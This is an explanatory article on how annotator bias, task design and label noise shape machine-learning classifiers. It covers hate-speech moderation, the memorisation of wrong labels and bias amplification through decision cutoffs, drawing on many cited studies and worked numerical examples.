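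The researchers then trained models on these labels. The models based on BERT wrongly flagged, on average, 100% of harmless posts that mentioned "bisexual" but only 3% of those that mentioned "Buddhist". False alarms were more common for groups less associated with competence in the Wikipedia text, and the trained annotators had also disagreed more about posts mentioning these groups. BERT could have picked up stereotypes from its earlier training text, but a simpler model without that earlier training showed the same pattern.

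The evidence for the last step in this chain is still weak. The models' errors were cases where they disagreed with the annotators' majority labels, so the models were not simply copying wrong labels. Some groups also appeared in far fewer posts than others, which could have made the models less reliable about those groups.

### Who draws the boxes

For *Uncovering labeler bias in machine learning annotation tasks* (2024), Haliburton, Leusmann and colleagues asked 98 people, divided equally among seven ethnic groups, to each estimate the incomes of 14 people from their portraits. The estimates varied with the labeller's ethnicity and with the ethnicity and sex of the person pictured. The effect of the pictured person's ethnicity did not clearly depend on who was labelling, so a diverse panel could still produce stereotyped labels. The findings largely matched those of *Investigating Labeler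 Bias in Face Annotation for Machine Learning* (Haliburton, Ghebremedhin and colleagues, 2023), which used portraits of people whose ethnicity crowdworkers had guessed.

People cannot tell someone's income from their face, so the 2024 study added a task with reference answers. In this task, 210 Mechanical Turk workers, 30 from each ethnic group, drew boxes around the vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists in ten road photographs. The researchers scored each box by dividing the area it shared with the reference box by the total area the two boxes covered. Accuracy differed between ethnic groups but not between men and women. Ethnic group accounted for roughly 8% of the variation in accuracy.

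Prejudice is unlikely to make someone draw a loose box around a car. The analysis did not account for workers' countries, equipment or experience, any of which could differ between the groups. Haliburton and colleagues warn against concluding that some ethnic groups are better at labelling in general. They also did not train a model, so the effect of these differences on a driving system is unknown.

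### The same tweets on five screens

The design of a task can change labels as much as some of these differences between people do. For *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), Kern, Eckman and colleagues randomly assigned 917 annotators to five versions of one task that differed only in how the questions were arranged. All annotators read the same definitions and examples, and three people judged each of the same 3,000 tweets in each version.

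| How annotators answered | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both labels on one screen, tick all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Hate speech question, then offensive language, for each tweet | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Offensive language question, then hate speech, for each tweet | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for the whole batch, then offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
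| Offensive language for the whole batch, then hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Annotators labelled a quarter more tweets as hate speech in the fourth version than in the first. Mostafazadeh Davani's results imply a difference of about the same size between people who rated a group's intelligence lowest and those who rated it highest, although the two studies used different posts and definitions.

Kern and colleagues could not determine why the versions differed. On the single screen, people may have ticked the first label that seemed to fit and moved on, or seeing the two labels together may have made them distinguish more sharply between them. In the two versions with batches, people applied each label less often when they had already been through all the tweets once, possibly because they were bored or tired.

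The researchers trained BERT models on each version's labels and tested them on the labels from all five. Models trained on the single-screen labels were the least accurate at detecting offensive language, averaging 77% across offensive and other tweets, while the rest scored 79% or 80%. For hate speech, accuracy ranged from 68% to 70%. The models' hate speech predictions agreed with one another more than the five versions' majority labels did, with chance-corrected scores of 0.75 to 0.84 compared with 0.48 to 0.60. Some of the disagreement in the labels would have arisen anyway, because each majority came from only three people.

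Instructions can also make labels differ between groups even when annotators are not prejudiced. Kern's tutorial included a cheerful tweet about getting a new apartment that used the word "bitch", and told annotators to label it offensive. In the tweets that Davidson and colleagues studied, the word appeared in 1.7% of black-aligned tweets and 0.5% of white-aligned ones. Annotators who followed the example would therefore mark a larger share of black-aligned tweets as offensive. Zampieri's rule that all profanity is offensive carries the same risk. Such labels are correct under the instructions, so checking the annotators' work would not reveal the problem.

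### Prejudice, stereotype, unfamiliarity or disagreement

An annotator who labels a harmless AAE tweet as offensive may dislike Black people, hold a stereotype without being aware of it, not know what a phrase in it means, or understand the tweet and still find it offensive. The studies can only partly separate these explanations, which call for different remedies.

Conscious prejudice is the easiest to measure, since people will state some of their views in a questionnaire. But the results do not isolate the effect of prejudice, because those who scored high on racist beliefs also differed in other ways. People who placed a high value on the freedom to say offensive things also rated anti-Black posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.47. Deliberate hostility is also a poor explanation for the results of the 2019 experiment by Sap and colleagues. The group that considered an author's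 likely race was more lenient on average than the group that saw only the tweet, whereas it should have been harsher if many annotators had wanted to penalise Black authors.

None of these studies measured unconscious stereotypes. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues asked people for their opinions of each group, and caution that such answers may be only weakly related to implicit bias.

The experiment with dialect hints is the best evidence that unfamiliarity with African American English (AAE) affects labels, because people who received a little extra information gave noticeably different labels from those who did not. A more direct test would compare annotators who speak AAE with those who do not, or check whether annotators understood the tweets. An annotator's race is a poor proxy for speaking AAE, since many Black Americans do not use the dialect.

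Some of the disagreement between annotators over certain words is legitimate. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), Chance, Pattichis and colleagues studied slurs that the targeted communities have reclaimed and use among themselves to express pride or friendship. They recruited Black, LGBTQIA+ and female annotators to judge posts containing a slur that their own community had reclaimed, 100 posts for each of three slurs. Chance-corrected agreement was only 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for an anti-gay slur and 0.21 for "bitch". Interviews with seven annotators suggested that their upbringing and experiences influenced their answers.

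These annotators belonged to the communities and still disagreed, so recruiting insiders does not guarantee a single right answer. Some developers therefore model annotators separately instead of taking a vote. However, only 21 people completed the task. They received no training, and the posts often lacked the context needed to judge the writer's intent, so some of the disagreement could be guesswork.

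### Language models as moderators

The classifiers in the older studies are now mostly outdated, as Perspective is being phased out and platforms are turning to large language models that receive a moderation policy as written instructions. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight such systems on the 300 posts about reclaimed slurs. Four were general-purpose models, including GPT-4o, and four were built for moderation, including Meta's Llama Guard 3. None reliably matched the community annotators, and all did worst on language that Black communities had reclaimed.

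When Chance and Chang also gave the models explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use, the models' explanations changed more than their decisions. In the 2019 experiment, by contrast, people given a hint about dialect or race were clearly less likely than those without one to say that an AAE tweet could offend someone. The models Chance and Chang tested are well behind the best of late 2026, which may do better. The poor results for Black communities also warrant some caution because the annotators agreed least about the n-word, so the answers treated as correct were least reliable there.

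The dialect problem also affects the safety filters of image generators. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested whether filters react to AAE itself or to any unusual text by comparing prompts in AAE with prompts containing a similar amount of random typing errors. The typing errors made almost no difference, but a filter called LatentGuard was oversensitive to AAE by 18.75 percentage points. Indian English, which also departs from standard American grammar, had little effect, so unfamiliar grammar alone does not explain the result well. Another filter, by contrast, missed toxic prompts slightly more often when they were in AAE.

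Such errors are harder to trace to annotators in language models than in the older classifiers. Developers train a language model on a vast amount of text before they train it to moderate anything. The model could link a dialect with abuse because of that text, the moderation labels or the preference labels that later shaped its answers.

Poor judgement of harmless speech extends beyond English dialects. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Sabadin, Harding and Kingston tested how well five openly available moderation systems could tell hateful messages from similar-looking harmless ones in 11 languages, such as an insult containing a slur and a friendly remark containing the same word. The system did worse than an individual native-speaking annotator in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages, but results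 in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet stayed close to chance.

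## When wrong labels average out and when models learn them

A model can be more accurate than the labels it learned from. Suppose annotators wrongly mark 30 of 100 similar harmless posts as offensive. Training pulls the model towards "offensive" 30 times and towards "harmless" 70 times, so it will usually learn that posts of this kind are harmless. It then classifies all 100 correctly, although only 70 of the labels were correct. The effect resembles a majority vote, with labels on similar posts taking the place of several annotators' labels on one post. Errors do not average out in this way when most of the labels for some kind of post are wrong, or when the training data contain only one post of that kind.

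### How much random error a model can tolerate

Take a task with two classes, offensive and harmless, and suppose annotators flip each label with the same probability e, whatever the post. Let p be the probability that a post of a given kind is truly offensive. The probability that it carries the label "offensive" is then

q = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

which rearranges to

q − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

When there are two possible labels and annotators randomly flip fewer than half of them, the more common label stays more common, but by a smaller margin. For example, if 90% of posts of some kind are offensive and annotators flip 30% of the labels, 66% of those posts will be labelled "offensive". A model that always predicts the more common label for these posts will still be right 90% of the time.

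With more classes, the wrong labels are divided among several alternatives, so the right label can be in the minority and still be the most common. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved the general limit. Suppose there are K classes, each label is wrong with probability α, and the wrong labels fall evenly on the other K − 1 classes. A class with true probability pₖ then appears among the labels with probability

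qₖ = α/(K − 1) + (1 − αK/(K − 1)) pₖ

As long as α is less than (K − 1)/K, the expression in brackets is positive and the classes keep their order. This limit on α is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten. If 80% of the labels in a ten-class task are wrong, an unambiguous example gets the right label 20% of the time and each wrong one about 9% of the time.

The proof has strict conditions. Errors must be equally likely for every class and spread evenly over the wrong answers. The training method must be consistent, meaning that its estimates of the label probabilities approach the true ones as the data grow. The guarantee applies only as the amount of data grows without limit, so a model trained on any particular dataset may still perform poorly.

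Beyond the limit, labels lead a model away from the correct answer. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, replaced every label in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a randomly chosen wrong one. Their network then classified 0.5% of new digits correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. Pictures of 7s had been given every label except "7", so the network had learned not to label them "7".

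Experiments had shown this tolerance of random errors before Priebe and colleagues published their proof. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly labelled images to MNIST for every correctly labelled one. A random label is right one time in ten, so about 89% of the labels were wrong, just inside the limit for ten classes. Their best network still classified over 90% of new digits correctly. Reaching that accuracy took a lot of data because random labels only roughly cancel out in a finite dataset. To reach 90%, the network needed about 2,000 correctly labelled images when there were ten randomly labelled images for each one, and about 10,000 when there were 50.

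### Why more data does not cure systematic error

Rolnick and colleagues also tested errors that favoured particular wrong answers, such as the digits that networks most often confuse with the right one. They used 20 noisy labels for every clean one. Accuracy was about the same as with evenly spread errors until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the right one. A general tendency to label tigers "cheetah" therefore does little harm if "tiger" remains the most common label for tigers.

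But in this experiment the errors depended only on the true class, not on the individual image. Real annotators may label most tigers correctly but mistake nearly all those in long grass for cheetahs. A model that can recognise long grass will learn the mistake as if it were a rule. The danger then depends less on the share of wrong labels in the whole dataset than on which label is most common for each kind of case the model can tell apart.

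Collecting more data in the same way makes this worse. Suppose a model learns the most common label among similar harmless posts in some dialect, and annotators err independently on each post. The table gives the probability that the most common label is wrong.

| Similar posts in the training data | Annotators wrong 40% of the time | Annotators wrong 60% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 32% | 68% |
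| 25 | 15% | 85% |
| 101 | 2% | 98% |
| 1,001 | Almost 0% | Almost 100% |

If annotators wrongly label a certain kind of inoffensive post as offensive 60% of the time, a model trained on five such posts has about a one in three chance that most of the labels will be correct. With a thousand posts, it has practically no chance. The model also becomes more confident as its estimate settles at a 60% probability that such posts are offensive. Testing will not reveal the problem if the same annotators labelled the test data.

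Even error rates below one half can do lasting damage if they differ between classes. Suppose annotators miss 30% of offensive posts and wrongly flag 10% of harmless ones. If 60% of the posts of some borderline kind are truly offensive, annotators will label 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 46% of them offensive. The model learns to call these posts harmless and is wrong 60% of the time, when calling them offensive would have been wrong 40% of the time. According to a formula that Priebe and colleagues quote for two classes, error rates of 10% and 30% can at most double the lowest error any model could achieve. The damage is limited to borderline posts, since even among posts that are certainly offensive, 70% still carry the right label. More data does not remove it unless the developers know the two error rates and correct for them.

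### How networks memorise wrong labels

Large neural networks, the type of model behind most current AI, have enough adjustable numbers to fit training examples one by one, so they can learn wrong labels instead of just the most common one. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) demonstrated this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as deer and cats. They replaced all the training labels with random ones, which left no pattern to learn. One of their networks still matched 100% of the random labels, but its accuracy on new photographs was 9.78%, about the same as guessing. A common safeguard, which penalises large internal numbers, stopped one type of network from fitting the random labels, but two other types still fitted them.

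When only some labels are wrong, networks often learn the general pattern first and the exceptions later. Correctly labelled photographs of deer change the network's weights in similar ways, so it soon recognises most deer. Those photographs then cause only small adjustments, because the network's output already matches their labels. A photograph of a deer labelled "cat" still causes a large adjustment each time the network trains on it, because the output is far from the label.

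Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, measured these adjustments in a network training on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels wrong. The adjustments from the wrong labels were about as large in total as those from all the correct ones, and mostly in the opposite direction. The researchers also switched off neurons one at a time, starting with those that mattered most to a prediction, until the prediction changed. For memorised examples this often took only about five neurons, far fewer than for correctly labelled ones.

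Memorisation can undo much of the protection against random labelling errors. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network on MNIST after changing about 72% of the labels at random, well below the 90% limit. The fully trained network classified only 34% of new digits correctly, but it would have scored over 90% if they had stopped training at the best moment. The labels contained enough information to learn the digits, but the network then fitted the errors in a limited set of examples.

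The network's inner layers still held information about the right answers. Ketha and Ramaswamy built a simple classifier from the activity in those layers, using the same corrupted labels, and it got over 80% of new digits right. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) studied small networks trained on addition modulo 113, where sums wrap around after 112 as hours do on a clock. These networks also learned the correct rule, even though 80% of the training answers were wrong, but their outputs didn't show it. By keeping only the strongest wave-like pattern in each neuron's weights, the researchers recovered almost perfect answers to new sums.

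Liu and Lu also found that their networks began to fit wrong labels slightly sooner than correct ones, and a small network trained on MNIST did the same. Each adjustment in these experiments used the entire training set, whereas developers usually train on small batches, which may explain why the result differs from earlier work. Stopping training early therefore cannot be relied on with every training method.

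Baygorrea and Gomes checked whether their networks had memorised individual labels or learned a pattern in the errors. After training, they drew new random errors for digits the networks had not trained on. The networks' predictions contained a lot of information about the wrong labels in the training data but almost none about the new ones, as one would expect if the networks had memorised the labels individually. All their tests used small datasets and artificial errors, and some of their other findings changed when each digit had only one possible wrong label.

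### Why a lone label is worth copying

Memorisation may look like a fault that better training would remove. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that a model often needs it to be as accurate as possible. He defined how far a training method memorises an example's label as

memorisation = Pr(a model trained with the example gives that label) − Pr(a model trained without it gives that label)

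The probabilities account for chance variation between training runs. The difference is close to zero if the model can predict the label from the rest of the data, and close to one if it gives the label only because that example was in the data.

Feldman's argument starts from the fact that many datasets have a "long tail" of rare cases. A collection of bird photographs, for instance, may include thousands of sparrows and a single picture of an unusual species from behind. If nothing else in the data resembles that picture, the model can get similar birds right only by memorising its label. Memorising it doesn't help if no such bird appears again, but one picture isn't enough to determine whether the species is uncommon or a one-off. To do well on the uncommon cases, the model therefore has to memorise the labels of the one-offs too.

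Fitting examples that are the only one of their kind can greatly reduce errors. Feldman considered a dataset of 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 kinds, where the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are then the only one of their kind. In a task with ten equally common classes, the best possible method would get about 15% wrong, and a method that failed to fit these examples would get about seven percentage points more wrong.

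The same reasoning applies to labels that might be wrong. If a lone label is more likely to be right than any alternative, copying it is the best choice. When annotators are right 95% of the time, a model that copies every lone label does far better on rare cases than one that ignores them. But it also copies the 5% that are wrong, because it can't tell which they are.

This is a mathematical argument about simplified data. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cautions that it is unclear how far such results carry over to typical datasets. The best direct test is still in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020). Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 models on ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the training images, and compared the models that had trained on a given image with those that had not. For 1,462 of the 50,000 test images, at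 least one memorised training image raised the chance of a correct answer by 15 percentage points or more. For 1,298 of these, only one training image had an effect that large.

A single training label can therefore determine how a model classifies similar new images, at least for about 3% of ImageNet's test images. However, Feldman and Zhang looked only at pairs of images with the same label, where the training image helped the model classify the test image correctly. They did not measure how often a wrong label causes a model to misclassify a similar image, although the same mechanism should produce that effect.

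### From one wrong label to a thousand wrong decisions

Suppose a harmless local saying that sounds like a threat occurs in 0.01% of social media posts. A training set of 10,000 posts will contain it once on average. An annotator who does not know the saying, or who clicks the wrong button, labels that post "abusive". Nothing else in the data contradicts the label, so the model learns it. If a platform then runs the model on 10 million posts, it will wrongly flag all of the roughly 1,000 that contain the saying.

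With the right label, the model could have got all 1,000 decisions right. If it had seen no example of the saying, it might have guessed and got perhaps half of them wrong. The wrong label would also add fewer errors if the model copied it only partly. If the label raised the chance of a wrong decision by 15 percentage points, the threshold in the ImageNet study, it would add about 150 errors.

When an annotator mislabels a saying through a slip of the mouse, the error is random. If a model learns the wrong label, the error becomes systematic. It also becomes group-dependent if only one community uses the saying, even though the annotator had no prejudice against anyone.

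Feldman's numbers allow a rough estimate for a whole dataset. About 8,500 of his 50,000 examples are each the only one of their kind. If 3.3% of these are mislabelled, the average rate that Northcutt and colleagues found in test sets, that makes about 280 wrong labels. Each kind that appears once in the dataset accounts for about 0.47 in every 50,000 future cases on average, so a model that copied all 280 wrong labels would get about 0.26% of later decisions wrong. This is far less than 3.3% because most wrong labels have plenty of correct ones around them. The real figure could be higher, since annotators probably make more mistakes on unfamiliar cases.

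### Common cases, rare cases and small groups

Liu (2021), in *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise*, extended Feldman's analysis to patterns that appear several times with a mixture of right and wrong labels. Liu assumed that a network that memorises everything reproduces the mixture, so if a fifth of a pattern's labels are wrong, the network gets a fifth of those cases wrong. Under this assumption, errors on common patterns do more harm in total than errors on rare ones, because common patterns come up more often.

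Errors on rare patterns are harder to repair. Most methods for correcting noisy labels rely in some way on comparing similar examples, and they help when most of a pattern's labels are right. If annotators err independently 20% of the time, the chance that most labels are wrong is about 0.04% for a pattern that appears 25 times but 20% for one that appears once. In Liu's analysis, correction can increase the model's confidence in a wrong label when most of a pattern's labels are wrong. A developer may therefore see overall accuracy rise while the rare cases remain wrong.

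Recent experiments suggest that networks also memorise examples more when they come from small groups. *FairDropout* (2025) applied Maini and colleagues' neuron test to a network trained on celebrity portraits. Predictions for 100 portraits from a minority group depended on considerably fewer neurons than predictions for 100 others. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) added one example to a set of coloured digits and measured how clearly the trained model revealed its presence. The score was 1.145 when the digit's colour was unusual for its class and 0.043 when the colour was usual. Neither experiment involved wrong labels, but both fit the idea that a single label influences a model more when there are few similar examples.

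Wrong labels may also be concentrated in such groups. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) tests training methods on data in which up to 60% of the labels in small subgroups are wrong and all other labels are unchanged. It describes this kind of label noise as a previously overlooked problem. In a two-class task, errors at a rate of 60% no longer cancel out, because most of the subgroup's labels are wrong. Yet if the subgroup makes up 2% of the data, only 1.2% of all labels are wrong.

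### When a lone wrong label does little harm

A model may ignore a wrong label if similar examples contradict it. Feldman points out that the model can then infer the right answer from the other labels, so memorising the wrong one is unnecessary and can reduce accuracy. Similarity here depends on the model's internal representation, which may not match human categories. In the example of the local saying, a model might classify it correctly despite the label if it had learned from other posts how people in that region joke.

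Training on correct labels can make a network much slower to memorise a wrong one. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization* (Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran, 2022) compared two networks of the same design, one trained on correct CIFAR-10 labels and the other on labels with 50% noise. Each was then trained on a single photograph of a deer labelled "cat". The network trained on correct labels took 99 steps to adopt the wrong label, and the other took two. The test was artificial, since in ordinary training other photographs of deer would keep moving the network back towards the correct label.

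Even after a network memorises a wrong label, the error may not spread to other cases. Feldman's argument assumes that a model's answer on one example is linked to its answers on others of the same kind, which is plausible for neural networks but not guaranteed. Liu and Lu found that once their networks were large enough to fit every wrong answer, enlarging them further generally improved their answers to new sums. Maini and colleagues confined most memorisation to a set of neurons reserved for it. When they switched those neurons off, the network's agreement with the wrong CIFAR-10 labels fell from 99% to 3%, with only a small loss of accuracy on the correctly labelled training images.

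## How a classifier can become more biased than its labels

A classifier (a model that sorts cases into classes) can overcome scattered wrong labels by giving the most common label to all the cases it can't tell apart. This can also widen a gap between groups. If annotators approve cases from one group slightly more often than cases from another, the classifier may approve every case from the first group and none from the second. Researchers use the term "bias amplification" when a model's predictions differ between groups by more than its training labels do.

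Suppose the only difference a model can see between applicants is whether they belong to group A or group B. In each group, 60% deserve approval. Annotators label group A correctly but reject a quarter of the deserving applicants in group B, so only 45% of that group gets the label "approve". A classifier that gives each applicant the more likely label will approve everyone in A and no one in B, which widens the gap in approval rates from 15 percentage points in the labels to 100 in the classifier's decisions.

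| | Approved in A | Approved in B | Agrees with labels | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annotators' labels | 60% | 45% | 100% | 92.5% |
| Likelier label for each group | 100% | 0% | 57.5% | 50% |
| Approve everyone | 100% | 100% | 52.5% | 60% |
| Random, in proportion to the labels | 60% | 45% | 51.3% | 50.5% |

Training rewards agreement with the labels, so it favours the second row even though approving everyone would be correct more often. The resulting classifier rejects every deserving applicant in B, whereas the annotators rejected a quarter of them.

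The model amplifies the bias at the last step, when it converts its estimates into decisions. Its estimates for A and B are 60% and 45%, only 15 points apart, but a 50% cutoff approves A and rejects B. Reporting the probabilities instead would avoid this amplification, provided the people reading them did not apply the same cutoff. Approving applicants at random with those probabilities would also keep the gap at 15 points. Both methods would still pass on the annotators' bias, and random approval would treat identical applicants differently.

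In *Mind the Gap*, Plecko and Bareinboim (2024) describe a company that hired 51% of male applicants and 49% of female applicants. A classifier trained on those decisions, with a cutoff between the two rates, recommends every man and no woman. They split the final gap into the part that already existed and the part that the cutoff adds. In a separate example with groups A and B, 15 percentage points of the gap already existed and the cutoff adds 85.

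A cutoff can also shrink a gap. If the annotators had rejected only a tenth of the deserving applicants in B, 54% of the group would have the label "approve". The classifier would then approve everyone in both groups, so its decisions would not show the six-point gap in the labels. Once annotators reject more than one in six, the classifier rejects everyone in B instead, so a small change in the annotators' behaviour can have a very large effect.

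Withholding the applicants' group from the model may not help much, because names, postcodes and other details often reveal it. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) analyses the case where annotators' errors depend only on the group. The bias that the labels add to the model's estimates is then the difference in average annotator error between the groups, multiplied by how clearly the applicants' details reveal their group. Suppose the difference in error is 15 points and a detail points to the right group 80% of the time. The model's estimates for applicants whose detail points to A and those whose detail points to B then differ by 15 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 9 points, at 57% and 48%. These are still on opposite sides of the cutoff, so the classifier approves 80% of A and 20% of B.

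### Voters whom a cutoff miscounts

A cutoff can distort results even when the labels are correct. *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction* (Dong, Schein and colleagues, 2024) examines a commercial file of about 260 million US voters that political campaigns use. The file contains each voter's estimated probability of belonging to each of five racial or ethnic groups, and nearly always lists the voter under the most likely one. Many Black voters have names and addresses that are more common among white voters, so the file lists them as white.

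In North Carolina, where most voters state their race when they register, the file had 28.2% fewer Black voters than the register. Inaccurate probabilities accounted for 16.3 points of the shortfall, and giving each voter the most likely label accounted for the other 11.9. Labelling voters at random in proportion to the probabilities would remove those 11.9 points, but it would lower the share of correct labels from 84.4% to 77.6%. Dong and colleagues instead choose all the labels together so that each group's total matches the sum of its probabilities. This also removes the 11.9 points, and it still labels 84.1% of voters correctly.

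They also proved that if a model's probabilities are accurate on average, this kind of bias can't exceed the model's average error. Such a model can therefore amplify bias only slightly if it is nearly certain about everyone. The danger is greatest when the available information barely separates one answer from the other, as with the applicants in groups A and B.

### What the measure measures

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, proposed a measure that compares each group's rate in the predictions with its rate in the labels. For a single yes-or-no decision, it is

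amplification = average over groups of s × (predicted rate − labelled rate)

where s is +1 for a group that gets the label more often than it would if group and label were unrelated, and −1 for a group that gets it less often. Group A contributes 1.00 − 0.60 = 0.40, and group B contributes −(0 − 0.45) = 0.45. The average is 0.425. With two groups, the measure is always half the growth in the gap, which here is 85 points. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a study of automated scoring for people learning English, uses the whole growth instead, which would give 0.85. Scores from different studies are therefore not always comparable.

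A positive score means the model amplifies the bias, and a negative score means it dampens it. A score of zero means the predictions are on average as skewed as the labels, so the model can still be unfair. The lottery, for example, scores zero but passes on the annotators' entire 15-point bias. A model that approved 60% of each group, the share that deserves approval, would score −0.075. With several labels, the score can also be zero because amplification on some labels cancels out dampening on others.

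Wang and Russakovsky illustrate the problem using COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Its bias amplification score was close to zero at almost every cutoff. But at all realistic cutoffs, the two racial groups they compared differed greatly in how often the tool classified people who did not reoffend as high risk.

A cutoff can shrink a gap as well as widen it, so *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) goes too far in claiming that any model trained to predict a biased outcome such as rearrest as accurately as possible will be more biased than its data. The evidence on COMPAS depends on the method. Plecko and Bareinboim separated the routes by which race can be linked to a prediction, and found that a 50% cutoff widened some of the differences.

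### Cooks, ovens and keyboards

The claim that models amplify social biases goes back to *Men Also Like Shopping*, by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017). They trained a model to name the activity in a photograph and describe who was doing it. Men were the cooks in 33% of the training photographs of cooking, but in only 16% of the model's predictions for new ones. The skew towards one sex grew by an average of five percentage points across 212 activities, though only 46% of the activities showed any amplification.

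Zhao and colleagues also tested a model that recognised objects in COCO, another collection of photographs. Wang and Russakovsky re-examined its predictions and found three flaws in the original measure. One was that it counted only positive links between a group and a label, so it could miss amplification when there were more than two groups. Another was that it did not account for how common each group was. Men appeared in 56% of the photographs with ovens, so the measure classed ovens as a male object, although men made up 71% of the people in the whole collection. The model linked ovens with women more strongly than the labels did, and the measure recorded this as a reduction in bias.

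The third flaw was that the measure did not show whether the bias came from the model's predictions of the object or of the person's sex. In photographs with keyboards, the share of men rose from 70% in the training data to 83% in the predictions. This rise came from the model labelling people near keyboards as men too often. It predicted keyboards in photographs of men less often than they appeared, although the rise alone could suggest the opposite. The measure that Wang and Russakovsky proposed separates the two kinds of error. Developers can avoid errors about people's sex altogether if the model does not need to predict it.

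Much of the amplification in COCO came from a badly placed cutoff. The model predicted "man" for 75.6% of the photographs, when the true figure was 71.2%. Moving the cutoff so that the two rates matched reduced the original measure of amplification from 0.040 to 0.001, while Zhao and colleagues' correction reduced it only to 0.021. Wang and Russakovsky did not repeat this test on the cooking photographs, so it does not show whether the cutoff also explains that result.

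They also warn that amplification can vary greatly between equally accurate training runs. In one test, they trained three network designs five times each on portraits, and the designs' scores overlapped too much to tell which was fairer. Researchers have since proposed more measures, and *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) compares several of them, including some for image captions.

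### Groups that are easy to recognise

The model knew nothing about the applicants in groups A and B except their group. In most tasks the model could find the answer in the content, but a person's group may be easier to recognise. The model can then use the group as a shortcut and learn the harder features later or not at all. For example, *BRIDGE the Gap* raises the possibility that a model scoring pupils' answers could learn to reward the phrasing of native speakers instead of the content.

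Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) tested this cause under controlled conditions in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*. They took collections of small pictures of clothes, animals and other things, and randomly labelled half of the kinds "positive" and the other half "negative". They repeated this with 20 random assignments so that the results would not depend on one split. To create two groups, they inverted the colours of some pictures. A network could detect the inversion with 100% accuracy on the clothes and 96% on CIFAR-100, which contains 100 kinds of small photograph.

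The researchers could then set the bias exactly by inverting a share ½ − ε of the positive pictures and ½ + ε of the negative ones. With ε at 0.3, for instance, they inverted 20% of the positive pictures and 80% of the negative ones. This made inversion a useful clue to the class, even though it had nothing to do with what the picture showed.

The networks did not amplify bias when inversion was unrelated to the class. When the two were related, the networks amplified the bias, usually by more as the relationship grew stronger. But when inversion perfectly predicted the class, the bias was already at its maximum and could not be amplified. On CIFAR-100 the networks even reduced the bias in that case, probably because they sometimes failed to detect that a picture was inverted.

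Medium-sized networks amplified bias least. Hall and colleagues suggest that small networks rely on inversion because they can't learn the harder features, while large ones can learn both and use inversion to make their predictions more confident. When the networks were penalised for large weights, amplification was lowest at a moderate penalty. That penalty was nearly three times the one that gave the best accuracy, so developers may have to give up some accuracy to reduce amplification.

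Training set size showed the opposite pattern, with amplification greatest for medium-sized sets and lower for very small or very large ones. A network trained on very few examples may not learn the link between inversion and class, so low amplification there doesn't mean the model is good. The researchers also checked whether amplification is correlated with overconfidence, meaning that a network is right less often than its confidence implies. The two were weakly related. They rose together among larger networks, but among small ones amplification fell as overconfidence rose.

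Amplification changed a great deal during training. At a skew of 0.3, it was strongest early on, when the networks did well on pictures that fitted the usual pattern of inversion and badly on the exceptions. It declined as the networks learned what the pictures showed, then rose slightly near the end.

To test whether this happened because inversion was easy to see, Hall and colleagues swapped the roles. The networks now classified pictures as inverted or not, and what each picture showed defined its group. This time the networks dampened the bias early in training. In another experiment, the researchers blended two photographs, one determining the class and the other the group. The networks dampened the bias when the group photograph was faint and amplified it when that photograph dominated.

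This is good evidence that amplification depends on how easy the group is to recognise compared with the right answer, but the study covered only pictures, two classes and two artificial groups. The finding might help explain false alarms about African American English, since a dialect may be easier to spot than an insult.

### Gaps in accuracy

A model can also be less accurate for one group than for another. Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, compare the gap in error between two groups when they share one model with the gap when each has its own:

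amplification = error gap with one shared model / error gap with separate models

A ratio above 1 means sharing a model widens the gap. The researchers derived this ratio for ridge regression, a method that fits a weighted sum of the features and penalises large weights. They also studied a version whose size can vary, as a simplified model of a neural network.

Sharing a model could amplify the gap even when the groups were equally large and no feature was misleadingly linked to either. In the setting where the penalty varied, models with more adjustable numbers than training examples generally amplified the gap, and amplified it more as the penalty weakened or training continued. Smaller models generally reduced the gap.

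This need not contradict the finding that amplification is strongest early in training, because the two studies measure different things. Hall and colleagues counted how often each group received a label, while Subramonian and colleagues compared the model's error across groups. Both results suggest that developers should check for amplification when they choose a model's size and training time. To do so, they need to know which group each test case belongs to.

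### When the skew comes from the labels themselves

Most of these studies show models amplifying correlations in the data rather than annotators' mistakes. Such correlations can exist even when every label is correct. A photograph of a woman cooking can be labelled correctly, and the skew may come from which photographs people put online. Hall and colleagues built the skew into their pictures and kept every label consistent with what the picture showed.

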